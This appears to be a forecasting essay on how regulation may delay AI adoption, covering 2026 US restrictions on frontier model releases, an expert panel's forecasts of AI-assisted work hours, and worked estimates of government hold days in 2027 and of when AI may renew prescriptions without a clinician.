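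The events of June 2026 fit the comparison with arms control rather well. The Commerce Department used export law to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners, then restored access to Mythos 5 first for selected Americans, whom Anthropic described as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A safety regulator would have had less reason to care about customers' nationality. But the government also kept GPT-5.6 from the American public, which looks more like the licensing of power stations.

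The argument is of limited use for most forecasts because it addresses whether regulation will stop AI-driven growth, not how long regulation might delay it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that rules may delay the effects. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, some eighty years after the first were built, so even imperfect controls can greatly affect a forecast of when a particular country will get a technology. The 2026 restrictions, which lasted 13 and 19 days, are far too short to test Erdil and Besiroglu's claim either way.

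### The expert panel's 18%

Murphy and colleagues' panel gave the most useful forecast of the four, because it has a date, a number and a range. In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist 4% of US work hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Superforecasters gave similar figures, and the median member of the public said 10% for 2030. The experts' typical 25th and 75th percentile estimates for 2030 were 9% and 28%.

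FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the time it saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all work hours.

Two data points fit very different growth paths. If the share of work hours that AI assists keeps growing by the same number of percentage points a year, it will reach about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by about 28% a year, it will reach 9% and 19% on those dates. The forecast for 2027 looks sound on either path, but only the second path reaches the forecast for 2030. Further out, the two paths differ roughly as the optimists and Narayanan and Kapoor do. AI would assist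 half of all work hours by late 2034 on the faster path and around 2061 on the slower one.

Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a 2024 baseline of 2%, which Bick's team later corrected to 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by multiplying the baseline by nine would have said 37% with the corrected figure, while one who pictured the workplace of 2030 directly might still have said 18%. It is impossible to tell how many reasoned each way, so a result well above 18% wouldn't prove that the experts underestimated AI.

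Regulation played little part in the experts' reasons for this forecast. Those who expected slow growth pointed to slow organisational change, manual jobs with no use for generative AI, and tasks that AI would take over entirely, which would remove them from the count of assisted hours. On drug discovery, by contrast, the doubters often cited the long trials the FDA requires. The experts' median forecast was that AI-discovered drugs would provide 25% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040. The same people thus rightly assumed a regulatory bottleneck for drugs but none for generative AI at work.

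The experts also forecast what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each of nine factors, including regulation, had significantly slowed adoption compared with popular expectations.

| Factor | Median forecast of the share who will name it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of integrating AI into firms | 40% |
| Unreliability | 40% |
| Regulation, poor data, cultural resistance | 30% to 35% each |
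| Cost, too few uses, lack of skills, social backlash | 20% to 25% each |

These are shares of future votes, so 30% for regulation does not mean that it has a 30% chance of delaying AI or that it causes 30% of the delay. The ranking is also weak, because the middle half of experts' answers ranged from 20% to 60% for both regulation and unreliability. Some experts wrote that governments were competing to help their companies, and that "regulation doesn't seem to be a priority now for the world". Others expected trouble from rules that differ between countries, and usually gave Europe as the example.

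The Forecasting Research Institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), repeated an earlier question about AI's impact by 2040 but did not update the 18%. It collected answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, the average expert's forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May the evaluator METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

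Models had covered most of the year's expected progress by early May, while use at work was rising about as the panel had forecast. This suggests that something other than the models' ability is setting the pace of use. Regulation could be the cause, but the evidence on workers doing identical tasks points more towards habits, training and how firms organise work. Bick and colleagues find that people who use AI for some tasks are more likely to take it up for others, as if they only had to learn it once. If that continues, the faster path for adoption is the better guess.

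| Forecast | Assumption about regulators | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | The law keeps AI out of most sectors | AI doing licensed work alone, at falling prices, in several large states |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Rules mostly enforce limits that safety would set anyway | Critical uses spreading within a few years of a rule's repeal, with no rise in accidents |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Governments may delay AI but will not stop it | Strict limits on training or use that all the leading countries keep for decades |
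| Murphy and colleagues' panel | Rules matter somewhat less than integration and unreliability | Assisted hours stalling in regulated sectors while they grow elsewhere |

### What is different about frontier AI

A gene therapy company must apply for approval and wait, so a forecaster can start from the filing date and a record of review times. By default, an American AI company can release a model without approval, though the government may interrupt the release. A forecaster of AI releases therefore has to estimate the chance of an interruption and its likely length from only a handful of cases.

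Officials have also changed how they intervene. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organisations got early access to their strongest models, through programmes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. For GPT-5.6, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government asked to approve access one customer at a time.

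Software crosses borders easily, which can weaken rules in the user's country and strengthen rules in the developer's. Italians got around their country's block on ChatGPT within days, but the June directive took Fable 5 away from customers everywhere. Robotaxi companies could launch in whichever state was willing, but an AI developer can't easily avoid its own government that way. Access to the strongest American models therefore usually depends on Washington, even for a customer in Brazil. A forecast about any model of a given ability depends instead on whether a developer in another country has one.

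One model also serves thousands of purposes. The FDA clears an AI device for a stated use, and a robotaxi permit covers a vehicle and an area, but the general release of a chatbot makes it available for legal questions, homework and programming all at once. A law against one of these uses hardly affects the release date, and it still applies if the model is released early. A single forecast of when regulators will allow AI therefore makes no sense. Of the two forecasts below, one covers the release of a model and the other covers one restricted use. Their inputs are judgements, kept simple enough to check and replace.

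### Days of government restriction in 2027

The first forecast is the number of days in 2027 on which government action will keep the most capable announced US model from general release. A day counts if, without the government's order or request, any customer could have used the model that day. Days when the company paused the model on its own or would have held it back anyway do not count. Two versions that differ only in their safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, count as one model. By this count, 2026 had 19 such days if Fable 5 was the most capable model after its return, and 27 if GPT-5.6 was.

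Suppose companies announce four models in 2027 that would each take first place. The government can hold a model back before release, as it did with GPT-5.6, or order a released model off the market, as it did with Fable 5. The forecast uses these inputs:

- The chance of no holds before release is 45%, of one hold 25%, of two 15% and of four 15%.
- Each hold lasts 15 days, close to the 13 days for GPT-5.6.
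- The chance of no order against a released model is 80%. There is a 15% chance of an order lasting 20 days, about as long as the one against Fable 5, and a 5% chance of one lasting 120 days.

The chance of no holds is high because GPT-5.6 is the only model that officials are known to have held back before release, and because companies can run government tests alongside their own. Anthropic's open-ended pause on general releases raises that chance further, since a government hold adds no delay to a model the company is already withholding. Four holds are as likely as two because officials would probably apply one policy to every model, as the SEC did when it rejected one bitcoin fund after another.

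The 5% chance of a long order allows for a shock. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks a major harm caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050, which is a little over 2% a year if spread evenly. Not every such harm would lead to a long order, but a political dispute could cause one even without a major harm.

The table gives the total days for each combination. The chance of a combination is the chance of its row times the chance of its column, so the chance of 0 days is 45% × 80%, or 36%.

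| | No order (80%) | 20-day order (15%) | 120-day order (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holds (45%) | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| One hold (25%) | 15 | 35 | 135 |
| Two holds (15%) | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| Four holds (15%) | 60 | 80 | 180 |

The chances, added up from the smallest total, pass 50% at 15 days and 90% at 60 days, so the median is 15 days and the 80% range is 0 to 60 days. A few very long cases raise the average to 26 days.

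Government testing before release is the closest thing to a regulatory gate for frontier AI, though no law requires it. If the forecast leaves out this testing, it still includes the chance of an order against a released model. Doubling the assumed testing delay lengthens each hold from 15 to 30 days.

| Version | Median | 80% range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 15 days | 0 to 60 | 26 days |
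| No holds before release | 0 days | 0 to 20 | 9 days |
| Holds last twice as long | 30 days | 0 to 120 | 44 days |

Holds account for about two-thirds of the average. Abolishing them might not give the public the strongest model 17 days sooner, because the developer might still withhold it for its own reasons.

The forecast depends most on the chance of no holds. If that chance were above 62.5%, the median would be zero, and a single launch could raise it that far. If the first of the four models goes on sale without interruption, four holds become impossible and two become less likely, so the chance of none rises from 45% to 63% and the median drops to zero. If the government instead holds the first model back, the chance of none falls to zero and the forecaster should raise the median immediately.

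The count could also come out too low because some holds may never become public. Altman announced the hold on GPT-5.6 the day it began, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with officials might move its launch date without announcing a hold. Because the government's testing framework for new models is secret, nobody outside would know. A forecasting question should state whose account settles it, and forecasters should expect the published count to be lower than the true one.

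### Prescription renewals without a clinician

The second forecast is the year when AI will be allowed to renew prescriptions without a clinician in states with half the US population. Utah began a trial in January 2026, but it has only about 1% of the population. A state counts if it legally permits these renewals and has at least one such service open to the public. Permission can come through a waiver or cover only a limited list of drugs.

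The nine most populous states together have just over half the population, so a few legislatures matter far more than the rest. If California, Texas, Florida and New York all refused, states with three-quarters of the remaining population would have to agree to reach half. Counting the states that have passed a law would therefore be a poor way to track this forecast.

| Step | Possible length in years, each equally likely | Starts |
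|---|---|---|
| Convincing evidence from Utah and any similar trials | 1, 2 or 3 | Start of 2027 |
| Legal permission in states with half the population | 2, 4, 7, 12, or not before 2060 | When the evidence is in |
| Companies ready to serve those states | 1, 3 or 5 | When the evidence is in |

The two-year case for permission assumes that Congress overrides the states, perhaps by passing something like the 2025 bill to let AI qualify as a prescriber. The last case, which has a 20% chance, covers lasting opposition from doctors or a harmful mistake that turns legislators against the idea. The spread is wide because states copy one another, so a few early adopters could prompt many others to follow or remain the only ones. Companies need time to arrange liability insurance, persuade pharmacies to accept the renewals and find someone to pay for them.

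The three steps can combine in 45 equally likely ways. If the evidence takes two years, the law seven and the companies three, the event happens nine years after the start of 2027, because the companies finish while the states are still deciding. Across all 45 combinations, the median is 2036 and the 10th percentile is 2032. The range has no upper end because there is a 20% chance that the event doesn't happen before 2060.

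Removing the gate means assuming that every state allows such renewals from the start of 2027. A sensible company would still want evidence that its software was safe, so this removes only the second step. Doubling the delay changes the lengths in the second step to 4, 8, 14 and 24 years and leaves the last case the same.

| Version | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2036 | 2032 to no date |
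| No legal gate | 2032 | 2029 to 2035 |
| Legal delay twice as long | 2043 | 2033 to no date |

In four-fifths of the combinations, the legal process finishes after the companies are ready, so the law is usually the binding constraint here. Repeal brings the median forward by only four years, because evidence and business preparation take about five. It has a larger effect on the upper end of the forecast, since the event is nearly certain by 2035 without the legal requirement but has a real chance of never happening with it.

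A company might also refuse to spend money on insurance and pharmacy agreements until enough states have changed their laws. The third step would then follow the second instead of overlapping with it, and the median would move three years later, to 2039, with the same laws. A forecaster who studied only how quickly legislatures act would miss this delay.

The lengths in the second step are the weakest inputs, and better ones exist. Over several decades, states have separately decided whether to let nurse practitioners and pharmacists prescribe without a doctor. The dates by which states with half the country's population had approved each change would make a good reference class, provided it includes changes that stalled. The forecaster should then consider whether legislators will trust software more or less readily than a trained nurse.

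The calculation also treats the steps as independent, though good results in Utah would probably speed up both the evidence and the laws. If a large state copied Utah in 2027, that would be reason to drop the 12-year case and move the median several years earlier. A new model with better medical knowledge would be a much weaker reason, because the software in Utah already renews prescriptions and most states have yet to decide whether to allow it.
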